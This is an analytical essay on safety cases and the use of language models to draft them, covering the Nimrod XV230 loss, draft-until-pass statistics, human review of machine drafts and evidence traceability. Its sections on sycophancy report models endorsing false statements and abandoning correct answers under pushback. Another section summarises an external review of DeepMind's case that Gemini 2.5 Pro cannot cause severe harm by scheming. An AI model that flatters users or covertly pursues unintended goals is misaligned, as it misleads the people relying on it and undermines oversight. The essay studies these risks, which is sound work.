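The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than thirty years. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. They headed for Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board.

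Leaking fuel had touched a pipe that ran at around 400 °C. The danger came from the original design and later modifications and had existed for decades. Crews and engineers had seen fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and become used to them. The aircraft then grew older and flew more operations while depending on a defence ministry distracted by reorganisation and cuts.

The ministry did have a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before the fire. According to the 2009 report by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, the manufacturer BAE Systems did most of the work, and the ministry's project team completed it with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems handed over its part with 40 per cent of the hazards still open and 30 per cent unclassified. The entry for the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started rated a fuel leak as improbable,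 although the fleet was having about 40 leaks a year. Hawkins quotes the report's conclusion that the safety case "was riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers."

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, since a very dangerous aircraft would probably have caught fire sooner. But they could learn much less from the early flights about old aircraft refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan. The files also contained a record of fuel leaks. An author who had started by asking how a Nimrod might catch fire would have had good reason to look it up.

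Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety", and his criticisms of safety cases in general include:

- excessive length and obscure language
- little input from the people who operate the system
- routine outsourcing to industry
- no attention to the age of the equipment
- audits that check only whether the author followed the process
- prior assumptions of safety

He recommended that the armed forces rename them "risk cases" and make them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

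Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the Nimrod disaster. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too heavily on one seriously flawed case. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss, and he wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. The disaster is strong evidence that an assumption of safety can survive years of safety work by several organisations, but much weaker evidence that safety cases encourage that assumption more than another method would, because the same people might have filled in a checklist just as carelessly.

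A language model could easily fix some of the faults on Haddon-Cave's list, since it can cut a document to a tenth of its length and replace obscure language with plain English. But a model-written Nimrod safety case might have been succinct, accessible and easy to understand and still have rated a fuel leak as improbable. The clear writing would have made that error easier to miss.

### Asking a model to show that a system is safe

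An engineer who asks a model to "show that the drone has enough battery charge" has already told it what to conclude, as the prompt for GPT-4's road-classifier case did. A person given the same request may come across inconvenient evidence while looking for support, as happened in the door-release case. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote the cases.

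Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The closest experiment to a request for a safety argument comes from mathematics. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so about 70 per cent of the time, but about 36 per cent when the prompt told it to check the statement first.

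These rates limit how much evidence a favourable answer provides. Even if GPT-5 had produced a proof for every true statement, the presence of a proof would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4 (1/0.29). For DeepSeek-V3.1 without the extra instruction, the maximum would have been about 1.4. Mathematicians can at least check the proof, and a model can in principle discover that a statement is false by working through it. A model without test data can't check a claim about the drone's battery this way.

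A model can also drop doubts it has raised when it agrees with its user. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then contradicted their answers. The models moved towards the objection in 58 per cent of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. They abandoned right answers most often when the objection came with a citation.

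Suppose a model lists cold weather as a reason to doubt the drone's endurance, and the engineer replies that earlier drones had no trouble in winter. If the model withdraws the doubt, the engineer may believe that somebody has considered the cold and ruled it out, when the only new information was the engineer's own reply.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in personal matters, where eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. None of these experiments involved safety cases, and current rates may be quite different because developers have since released several generations of models.

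### Drafting until a version passes

Writing a safety case by hand takes so long that an author whose draft fails an internal review has good reason to find out why. An author using a model can ask for another draft instead. Submitting the first draft that passes, like choosing the one with the fewest comments, makes approval less informative, and the more attempts the author made, the less informative it is.

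In a made-up example, an internal reviewer passes a draft safety argument with probability 0.80 if the drone's battery is good enough and 0.20 if it is not. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises confidence that the battery is good enough from 0.90 to 0.973. Suppose instead that the company generates up to five drafts, stopping when one passes, and that the reviewer's verdicts are independent of each other. If the battery is poor, all five drafts fail with probability 0.80^5, or about 0.33, so at least one passes with probability 0.67.

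| Maximum number of drafts | Chance of a pass, good battery | Chance of a pass, poor battery | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.930 |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.910 |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.901 |

With 20 attempts, the company will almost certainly have a draft that passes, whether the battery is good or poor. A regulator who sees only that draft, and believes it was the first, will put the chance of a poor battery at 2.7 per cent when it is still about 10 per cent. This error occurs even though nobody has lied and the reviewer has been equally careful with every draft.

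The regulator would have learned far more from the rejected drafts. Suppose the company rejected two drafts and submitted the third. That sequence has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032, if the battery is good and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.128, if it is poor. The ratio is 0.25, so a regulator who knew the history should lower their confidence from 0.90 to 0.69. A regulator who knew only about the third draft should raise their confidence instead.

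The example assumes that reviews are independent, which overstates the risk of accepting an unsafe system in most real reviews, because a reviewer who opens a failed flight-test report will reject every draft that relies on it. But a tired reviewer reading a fifteenth version may be less likely to open the report. Revising a case is proper if the developer has fixed the drone or run a missing test between versions. A regulator could reasonably ask how many versions there were and what changed besides the text.

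### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

An author's confirmation bias is easiest to see when someone with the opposite aim examines the same argument. In 2025, the AI company Google DeepMind published a safety case to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company claimed that a scheming model would need both some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm. It then used test results to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

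In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They took this approach from Leveson and recommend it as a way to counter confirmation bias in the people who write a safety case. They praised the case for its clarity and for listing some of its own possible defeaters, but they found several unresolved problems.

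The most serious problem concerned the first branch. DeepMind had supported it with the claim that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Someone who believes this can think of many harmless employees who fit the claim, but Barrett and colleagues looked for exceptions. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people caused severe harm without stealth because they had access to a powerful system whose ordinary controls failed.

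They then looked for the evidence behind the claim. The safety case described it as "threat modelling and examples", but they found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. Specialists wrote this case, but a GSN diagram of it would include a labelled evidence circle with very little behind it. On the second branch, they judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those tests, and only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

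The review also has limits. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues set a threshold that included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts as an exception by their definition. They also judged the document by the standard for a decision to deploy a system, while acknowledging that it may have been exploratory research. People who set out to find a system unsafe can also favour evidence for that conclusion, and gaps in a safety argument do not show that the system is dangerous.

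Their team of six spent about four person-months on one round of comments. If a developer can generate a new version of a safety case in an afternoon, outside reviewers working at that pace could examine very few of those versions.

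## Whether an expert's check makes up for a machine's draft

The usual reply to these worries is that nobody will submit a machine's draft unread. A language model drafts the drone's safety case in minutes, and an engineer who knows drones finds and corrects the errors. On this view, the finished case is no worse than a hand-written one, and it costs less because checking takes less time than writing.

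Kirilenko (2025), in *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development*, would let a model rewrite only results that other software has already sorted. He would also require every statement to link to evidence that somebody can rerun, and a qualified person to sign the final argument. He is chief product officer at Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, so he has a commercial interest in whether an expert's check is enough. Lawyers take a similar position on government in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, which accepts that models can do useful analysis for US agencies if staff review the output rigorously and procedures "ensure that oversight actually takes place".

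The defence has considerable merit. People make mistakes too, and the Nimrod safety case, written without a language model, rated a fuel leak as improbable. Engineers have always reviewed each other's drafts. Some machine errors are also obvious. Graydon and Lehman show an AI-written summary from a Google search on safety cases for "PES", which in this field presumably means programmable electronic systems. The summary expanded "PES" as personal protective equipment and discussed masks, gloves and body suits. An engineer would reject that in seconds. It is much harder to notice that a calibration record belongs to the drone with the next serial number, and the defence depends on experts catching that kind of error as well.

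### What researchers have tested

Graydon and Lehman examined whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for using language models in certification. They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and one position paper. Twelve cited possible improvements on fallible human work, and six cited possible cost savings. Eight reported a study of how well the models did the task.

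Four works quizzed a model about the notation, as the 2023 study of GPT-4 did. Typical questions asked how many kinds of element a goal structure has, or whether one element can have several below it. A model can do well by repeating the online manuals. Graydon and Lehman also object that the quizzes confuse a drawing with the thing it stands for. A model that draws a correct tree about the drone's battery has shown that it knows GSN, but not that it knows about batteries. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* makes this leap when it reports that GPT-4 Turbo is "highly adept" in a notation for recording doubts and takes this as a sign that the model could generate a diverse range of doubts.

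Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something that a person had written. One group asked a model for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and had assessors mark each as a complete match, a partial match or no match. The model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters". The study by Gohar and Lutz that supplied the drone's battery claim was a test of the same kind. The examples had been published before the models' training data was collected, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small examples from academic papers, which leave out much of the work that a real aircraft case needs to satisfy guidance such as DO-178C for software. Other researchers complained that the model had not produced the "right number" of defeaters, and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number is.

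The remaining studies compared several models, or several ways of prompting them. Researchers usually ranked them by how closely their output matched a human-written original, so these comparisons share the weaknesses of the replication tests. They can help somebody choose a tool, but even the best one may be unfit for the job.

Graydon and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that no evidence showed language models had an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field. Newer models have replaced the ones in those studies, but the Baidu Apollo study later that year was another replication test.

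The defence could still be right despite all of this, because it requires only the corrected draft to be good. Its central premise is that experts find the errors. The survey provides no evidence for or against this, because none of the three kinds of test measures what a person does with the draft.

### Catching every hollow item

Suppose the model's draft for the drone contains ten hollow items, such as an invented report or a calibration record for another drone. Suppose also that the engineer has a 60 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of catching all ten is then 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent.

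| Chance of catching each item | Chance of catching all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 0.05 |

Even a very good reviewer, who catches 19 of every 20 hollow items, misses at least one in 40 per cent of drafts. Nobody has measured what share reviewers catch in safety cases. In the radiology experiments on automation bias, readers gave the right answer between 20 and 89 per cent of the time when the machine's advice was wrong, so 60 per cent seems a reasonable guess.

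The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the engineer has a 60 per cent chance of having time to open every file, and otherwise opens none. The average number missed is still four, but the engineer now has a 60 per cent chance of catching all ten and a 40 per cent chance of catching none. Real reviewers probably fall between these two cases. An engineer who checks serial numbers tends to catch every wrong serial number, and one who has never flown in winter tends to miss every problem with the cold.

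A second reviewer with the same 60 per cent rate raises the chance that somebody catches a given item to 84 per cent, and the chance of catching all ten to 17 per cent. A third raises the chance of catching all ten to 52 per cent. These gains also depend on the reviewers' errors being independent, and reviewers who trained together, or who read each other's comments first, will share some blind spots.

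An expert's check is more useful for rejecting a draft than for correcting it. If a draft contains ten hollow items, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of such items will find six on average and will almost certainly find at least one. Six hollow items are reason enough to send the whole draft back. But if the reviewer only corrects the ones found, as "the expert fixes the errors" suggests, about four will remain in the approved draft.

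The defence does not require reviewers to catch every hollow item, since it only claims to match cases written by hand. If an engineer's own draft contained three hollow items, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent would leave 1.2 of them on average. To do as well with the model's ten, the reviewer would have to catch 88 per cent. If the model's draft contained only two, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent would leave 0.8, fewer than in the engineer's draft. The comparison therefore depends on how many hollow items each kind of draft contains and how many of them reviewers catch, and researchers have measured neither.

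### Supervising is a different job

Graydon and Lehman draw the safety process as a chain from planning through hazard analysis, requirements and design to the safety argument, with people producing and reviewing the work at each step. When a model produces the work, people supervise instead. The performance of the whole system, including the people, is what matters, but Graydon and Lehman point out that supervision is a different task and that we don't know how well people do it.

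They list 14 open questions, and suspect that automation will make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. Several of the questions concern things that an author notices while working and a supervisor might not: evidence against the claim, a need for more evidence, or a quirk of the system that calls for an unusual kind of evidence. Suppose this drone carries its battery next to a radio transmitter that gets hot. An engineer assembling the evidence by hand would probably have handled the drone, and might ask for a temperature test that most drones don't need. A supervisor reading a tidy draft that cites the usual flight test and calibration record would see nothing to prompt that request. Other questions include whether the argument goes to the right depth and whether its citations of evidence are any good.

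Bloomfield thinks that what the writers learn by struggling to write a safety case matters as well as the document. He notes that British nuclear principles treat safety cases as a way for an organisation to show that it understands its plant. If checking a machine's draft produced an equally good document but left the engineers knowing less about the drone, comparing the documents would not reveal the loss, which might show up only when a drone behaved oddly and nobody knew why.

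He has also tested one kind of check. He gave Gemini Pro, a Google model, 285 claims from real safety cases and had it turn each into a simple logical statement with a subject, a verb and an object. The model then turned each statement back into English for comparison with the original. In 101 cases the two versions matched directly, in 148 the meaning survived with minor differences, and in 36, or 13 per cent, the meaning changed or was partly lost. One claim about "internal and external" abnormal conditions came back without those words. At that rate, about four claims would be altered in a safety case with 30.

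Comparing the two English versions is quick, and it exposed the large losses, but Bloomfield warns that it can hide an error made in the first translation. One of the 285 claims, "Threat assessment by system architecture", had no verb. If the model had guessed "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", the translation back into English would have repeated the guess in a natural sentence. The experiment was preliminary, and the format was too simple to express most qualifications, so the 13 per cent figure is weak evidence about current drafting tools. The weakness in the check applies more widely, because the reviewer was relying on the model's own translation to judge its work.

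Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report about AI agents, recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the "time, training, authority, and domain expertise" to make a difference. For the drone, that means someone who has hours to open the files, knows how models go wrong, can stop the submission, and understands lithium batteries. Companies often have someone with the battery expertise. The other three conditions depend on management, and people who defend a machine's draft because an expert checked it usually assume they are met.

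### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expresses the worry about supervision in formulas. The paper is about hazard analysis, which means listing what could go wrong with a system. A safety case then argues about the hazards on that list. Siddique measures quality by the share of a system's real safety problems that the finished analysis identifies.

Suppose the drone has 100 such problems. In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85 of them and a language model finds 65. If the engineer then reviewed the model's list at full ability, they would find 85 per cent of the 35 it missed, bringing the total to about 95. That is ten more than the engineer finds alone, and it is the best case for the draft-then-check defence.

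Siddique argues that engineers won't review at full ability, because a finished list narrows what they consider. He calls this the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms. Each mechanism leaves the reviewer with a fraction of the ability left by the previous one. The drone examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | What it looks like for the drone | Share of ability left | Problems found out of 100 |
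|---|---|---|---|
| None | The engineer reviews at full ability | 1 | 94.8 |
| Scope framing | The list covers motors and batteries, so the engineer doesn't think of a pilot misreading the display | 0.8 | 88.8 |
| Attention allocation | The engineer spends 70 per cent of the effort verifying what is on the list | 0.3 | 72.1 |
| Confidence asymmetry | The engineer thinks of cold weather, then drops it because the model didn't list it | 0.7 | 70.0 |
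| Time compression | A manager who saw the draft appear in minutes cuts the work from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 | 68.0 |

Multiplying the four fractions leaves the reviewer with about a tenth of their ability. Write *m* for the model's share of the problems, *h* for the engineer's share when working alone, and *s* for the fraction of ability left. The result for one reviewer is then:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

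The reviewer adds 3 problems to the model's 65, where an unaffected reviewer would have added 30. The final list has 68 problems, 17 fewer than the engineer would have listed without help.

These inputs are illustrative. Siddique says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and that he chose values that seemed consistent with research on automation bias. The closest empirical result he cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, who did 19 percentage points worse with AI help on a task outside the AI's abilities. This supports the idea that AI help can make people's work worse, but it doesn't show how large each fraction is.

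Two of his assumptions look too harsh. He assumes that effort spent on verification contributes nothing to discovery, although an engineer who opens the flight log to verify one line may well notice something else in it. He also multiplies the mechanisms as separate fractions, even though he says that time pressure makes the other three worse, so his calculation may count some of the same effect twice.

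Suppose a system has 100 problems, of which a model finds 65 and an engineer working alone finds 85. If the engineer reviews the model's list instead, they must find 20 of the 35 problems it missed to match their own total. That is 57%, or about two-thirds of their usual rate. Expert review makes up for the machine's draft only if real reviewers keep about two-thirds or more of their normal ability, which an experiment could measure.

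Siddique also calculates how good the model must be for the review to do no harm. The paper prints a threshold of 0.74, but its own formula gives about 0.84 with the same inputs. The higher figure is right, since a model that found 74 of 100 problems would leave the reviewed list at about 76, well short of the 85 the engineer finds alone. So the model would have to find almost as many problems as the engineer does, and the review would then add only one or two to the draft.

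All of this concerns omissions. The formula assumes that the reviewer verifies the model's entries perfectly, and the score counts only real problems found, so false entries don't lower it. If the model listed an inaccurate battery monitor as a hazard and then cited an invented calibration record to dismiss it, the analysis would still receive full credit for that hazard. The ten hollow items in the earlier example would leave the 68 unchanged, so the two calculations describe separate losses, and a real draft could have both.

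### Four ways of dividing the work

Siddique argues that the same tool can help or harm depending on who does what, and when. He compares four arrangements:

- The model drafts and people review. He calls this the unexamined default in current research.
- People and the model work separately, without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst then merges them.
- People do all the reasoning, and the model handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards.
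- A person completes an analysis first and then asks the model what is missing.

He reports scores of 68, 88, 84 and 90 per cent respectively, against 85 for an engineer alone. But he assumes three people plus the model for the 88 and one reviewer for the 68. Three reviewers of the model's draft would reach about 73. He also applies the 40 per cent cut in time only to the 68, although his descriptions of working separately and of starting with the person both allow for time pressure.

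The next table compares the arrangements, with one engineer throughout. The last column uses his rule that 40 per cent less time means finding 40 per cent fewer problems unaided.

| Arrangement | Published score | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85 | 85 | 51 |
| Model drafts, engineer reviews | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| Engineer and model work separately | 88 | 84 | 76 |
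| Engineer reasons, model formats | 84 | 84 | 50 |
| Engineer first, then model | 90 | 90 | 67 |

With full time, reviewing a machine's draft is still clearly the worst option, so Siddique's main conclusion holds after the correction. But working separately is no longer better than the engineer working alone. The model contributes almost nothing to the published figure of 88 per cent, and the formula gives the same figure for three people without a model. The figure cannot go higher because Siddique assumes that everyone shares blind spots covering 12 per cent of the problems.

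The last column gives the best argument for having experts review machine drafts. If the company is going to cut the hours anyway, an engineer who reviews a machine's draft finds 68 problems, while one working alone finds 51. Starting with the person then finds only as many as reviewing a draft. The column's rule is crude, since experts tend to find the obvious problems early and would probably lose less than 40 per cent. Still, a company that adopts the arrangement and shortens the schedule can't expect the 90 in the table.

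The human-first arrangement gets its extra five points from the model's suggestions. The engineer misses 15 problems. Siddique assumes that the model could find 65 per cent of them, that following the engineer's way of dividing up the system reduces this ability by 30 per cent, and that the engineer accepts 70 per cent of what the model finds.

Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in a project report. The two lists covered many of the same core risks, and he valued having a second opinion. Neither model found the defeater he judged most important, although they found the general class it belonged to. He also worried that long, persuasive lists could overwhelm readers and replace thinking, and that two models with similar training are not independent.

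A regulator can't tell from the finished analysis how the engineer and the model shared the work. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical when one reflects an engineer's own reasoning and the other is a model's list that somebody tidied up. He suggests that assessors ask how the work was shared on each part of the analysis, what evidence shows that the model was good enough if it went first, and how many entries came from the model with only editorial changes. These questions are sensible, but the regulator would usually have to take the developer's word for the answers.

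### What checking costs

Whether the machine route is cheaper depends on what the check involves. Kirilenko thinks the time savings are "very real", but he advises companies to think again if a model saves ten hours of work and adds ten hours of oversight. Graydon and Lehman are more sceptical. They argue that the expensive part of a safety case is gathering data and thinking about it, and they ask how much anyone can save by automating some typing.

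Suppose the drone's safety case takes 100 hours by hand: 70 to read the evidence and work out the argument, and 30 to write it up. A model might cut the writing to 2 hours. If the engineer still spends 70 hours on the evidence, plus 10 comparing the draft with it line by line, the job takes 82 hours, a saving of 18 per cent. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultants claim reductions of 60 to 80 per cent in certification effort. Even a 60 per cent reduction would leave only 40 hours for the whole job. After the 2 hours of writing, the engineer would have 38 hours for reading and checking instead of 80, so the company would have to give up about half of the work that the defence relies on.

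The savings could be larger where the work really is clerical. Kirilenko imagines a model that condenses a 50,000-line report on software defects into ten patterns in 45 seconds. An engineer can check those ten patterns against the report fairly quickly. But checking that the model didn't miss a pattern could take as long as reading the whole report. That is presumably why he wants conventional software to sort the findings before the model sees them.

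Graydon and Lehman also question the comparison with unaided people. If models are useful because they have learned common patterns of argument and common defeaters, a company could instead give its engineers those patterns and a checklist of defeaters. For the drone's battery, the checklist might cover cold weather, ageing cells and the calibration of the monitor. A careless engineer could tick every box without looking, but a checklist wouldn't add an invented flight-test report to the argument, as a model could.

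An experiment could compare all three approaches by having some engineers write the drone's safety case by hand, some check a model's draft, and some write by hand with a checklist. Independent experts who knew about every fault in the drone's files would then count the faults each group missed and the hollow items it left in. Siddique calls for controlled studies of his four arrangements, and Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on how well people supervise. Any such study should give every group the same number of hours. Otherwise, a group that checked drafts in half the time might do worse only because it was rushed.

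## Tracing claims to evidence: what it proves and what it does not

Evidence traceability means that a reviewer can follow every claim to an identified, versioned artefact and open it. This works well for catching documents that a model has invented, but a genuine document may still not support the claim.

### Five questions about one citation

Suppose a model drafts the safety case for a survey drone, serial number 0047, and writes, "Calibration record CR-012, revision B, confirms that the battery monitor is accurate to within two percentage points." A reviewer can ask five questions about this citation, each harder to answer than the last.

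| Question | Answer for CR-012 | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the artefact exist? | Yes, the company's document register lists it | A script |
| Is it the version cited? | Yes, the file is revision B and nobody has changed it since the technician signed it | A script |
| Does it contain the stated result? | Yes, the largest error was 1.8 percentage points | A script if the number sits in a fixed field, otherwise a reader |
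| Does it bear on this claim, for this configuration and use? | No, the technician calibrated the monitor in drone 0048 | A script can compare serial numbers, but an engineer must judge most other differences |
| Is it enough? | No, since it says almost nothing about this drone | An engineer |

The citation passes three checks but is still almost hollow, because CR-012 would read exactly the same if the monitor in drone 0047 showed 100 per cent when the battery held 60 per cent.

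A script would catch the wrong serial number only if somebody had entered the number in a fixed field in both the record and the safety case. Checks for other mismatches are harder to automate. Suppose the model had cited the right record, but the technician had calibrated the monitor in a workshop at 20 °C and the drone will fly in the cold in January. A script can't flag the difference unless an engineer has already written a rule about temperature.

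Even a relevant record may not be enough, because how much evidence is needed depends on the consequences of being wrong, which the record doesn't contain. An engineer who knows that these monitors drift slowly might accept one calibration from a month ago if the drone will fly over empty fields, but might want a check before every flight if it will cross a crowded beach.

A script can look up 400 identifiers in seconds, but a person needs several minutes to compare one sentence with one document, and engineers may argue for days about whether the evidence is sufficient. Companies can therefore easily report how many links work, which makes it tempting to check nothing further.

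### Identifiers, hashes and records

A document register gives each artefact an identifier, such as CR-012, and a revision letter. Someone can still change the file without updating either, so some systems also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code. Changing one digit in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

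Suppose the shortest test flight lasted 14 minutes and somebody later changes the report to say 31. The altered file's hash will no longer match the stored one, so a script that compares the two will detect the change. But if somebody invents a report and then records its hash, the hashes will match. The script will also miss a change if whoever alters the file can replace the stored hash. Saving the same report in another format can cause a false alarm, because it changes the hash but not the results.

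Records of the drone matter as much as records of the tests. A configuration record lists the parts in each drone by serial number. If the record shows that drone 0047 carries monitor M-311, a script can search for a calibration of M-311 instead of accepting any document with "calibration" in its title. If a technician replaces the monitor on Monday, the script can flag the previous Friday's calibration as out of date. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want this kind of link for medical devices. In their example, a software change alters when an infusion pump warns of a blocked line, and the system finds the related requirements, tests, complaints and earlier review decisions for experts to re-examine.

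Provenance data records who or what produced an artefact, when, and from which inputs. For CR-012, it might name the technician, the reference meter and the meter's calibration certificate. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV specifications define a common form for storing such data.

Provenance matters more when software does the work. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands, results and files. From these it builds a claim-to-evidence graph, a diagram whose arrows show, for example, which command produced a file, which test checked it, and which result supports a claim. If an agent wrote that the drone had completed 500 simulated missions, a reviewer could follow the arrows back from the claim to the command's output and see that the simulator had crashed during the first one.

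In one of the two demonstrations, an agent added a function to an existing program that finds routes through networks. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the graph showed that the agent wrote and tested the main function, then noticed a problem with missing points, fixed it and tested again. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behaviour.

LEDGER copies the underlying records automatically, but a model decides how to group them and which arrows to draw, and it can get this wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records visible. They haven't tested whether reviewers find more errors with it.

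These links are more useful if the safety case must also visibly mark any claim without one as unsupported. GSN's hollow diamond already does this for claims that the author has left undeveloped. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a "source-linked safety item", in which each generated statement carries its source documents and their versions, the assumptions behind it and any warning flags. Experts would rate whether the source directly supports, partially supports, doesn't support or contradicts the statement. Gangopadhyay and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the proposal, but they plan to measure whether it reduces unsupported claims and expert review time.

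If the rule makes an unlinked claim stand out as a problem, a developer can hide the problem by having the model attach the nearest available file. CR-012 would satisfy the rule, but an unlinked claim would have been more useful to the reviewer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act study

The wildfire-monitor study is the most detailed attempt to measure traceability in generated cases. Its 70 cases covered seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which manufacturers must document the security of products with digital parts. In those cases, 307 evidence items, or 86.2 per cent, pointed to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues say that this share doesn't measure whether the cases are valid.

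The 307 references came from only 42 different source entries, so each entry was cited about seven times on average. That can be legitimate, since one security test may be relevant to several requirements. But a reviewer who counts 307 references could easily overestimate the amount of independent evidence, as happened with the single nail test of the Boeing 787's battery. Only 22 of the 42 entries had a file extension such as ".pdf". A script might be unable to identify which files to open for the other 20, so the percentage leaves some doubt about whether every named source exists as a file.

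The study also tested a checker, software that decides whether a passage supports a given sentence, a task called natural language inference. The checker used BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots. Ikhwantri and colleagues trained it on about 2,700 pairs of statements from 40 of the generated cases, covering four requirements, then tested it on an independent auditor's records for the other three. It was right 88 per cent of the time. The same kind of checker scored 70 per cent in a similar test when its training pairs came from a model that had no access to the company's documents.

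The test had only 24 pairs, so 88 per cent means about 21 right answers, and the true figure could plausibly lie between about 69 and 96 per cent. A second version, which also received the intermediate steps of each argument, was right on 83 per cent of 30 pairs.

The examples of missing support are a bigger weakness than the small sample. The method creates them by pairing a piece of evidence with an unrelated claim from the same level of the argument. For the drone, that would be like pairing the calibration record with a claim about propeller strength. Software can learn to reject such pairs from the difference in subject alone. But the record for drone 0048 and the claim about drone 0047's monitor concern the same subject and share nearly all their words, so a high score on unrelated pairs gives little reason to expect the checker to reject that pair.

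Even a checker that really was 88 per cent accurate would leave engineers a lot of work. Suppose a case has 400 citations, 40 of them faulty, and the checker misjudges one in eight of both the good and the faulty ones. It flags 35 faulty citations and 45 good ones, so fewer than half of its warnings are correct. If a better drafting model leaves only 4 faulty citations, the checker flags three or four of them along with about 50 good ones. Opening about 53 documents is much less work than opening 400. But an engineer who finds that nine warnings in ten are false may start to dismiss them, and the faulty citations that the checker misses are probably the ones that look most like good ones.

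The product's own expert, also an author of the paper, agreed with the software less often than its headline score suggests. The expert reviewed 60 verdicts from four versions of the software. The published percentages imply agreement with only 5 of the 12 verdicts from the version that scored 88 per cent, and with 9 of the 18 from the version that scored 83 per cent. The expert could also answer "unsure", so the rest were not all disagreements. The gap may exist because the test labels reflected how the auditor had arranged the records, while the expert judged the technical content. Twelve verdicts are too few to settle the matter, but the 88 per cent figure is not a sound basis for deciding which citations can go unread.

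### A reactor's safety report in 53 sections

*From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara) describes a pilot at Idaho National Laboratory that combined most of these methods to draft a safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The team split about 140 documents into passages and labeled each with the document's name, the page, a hash and the time the software read it. The software also marked each version of a document as current or superseded, and used superseded versions only when the current documents didn't provide enough information.

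The report needed 53 sections. Six covered systems that this reactor doesn't have, and the model drafted the other 47. The run took about 90 minutes. The model had to cite a passage for every factual statement and insert a marker wherever it had no information on a required topic. It left 201 markers in 28 sections.

The markers are probably the most useful result. Mandelli and colleagues point out that a human author might have hidden the missing information behind fluent prose. Their software could look for gaps because US guidance lists the topics that each section must cover. A drone company without such a list would have to write one, and the software would mark cold weather as a gap only if somebody had put it on the list.

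The software also scored how similar in meaning each drafted sentence was to the passages it had retrieved, and flagged any sentence that scored below 0.30 against its closest passage. The team chose this threshold by trying it on the reactor's own documents. They do not report how often flagged sentences were wrong, or how many wrong sentences were not flagged.

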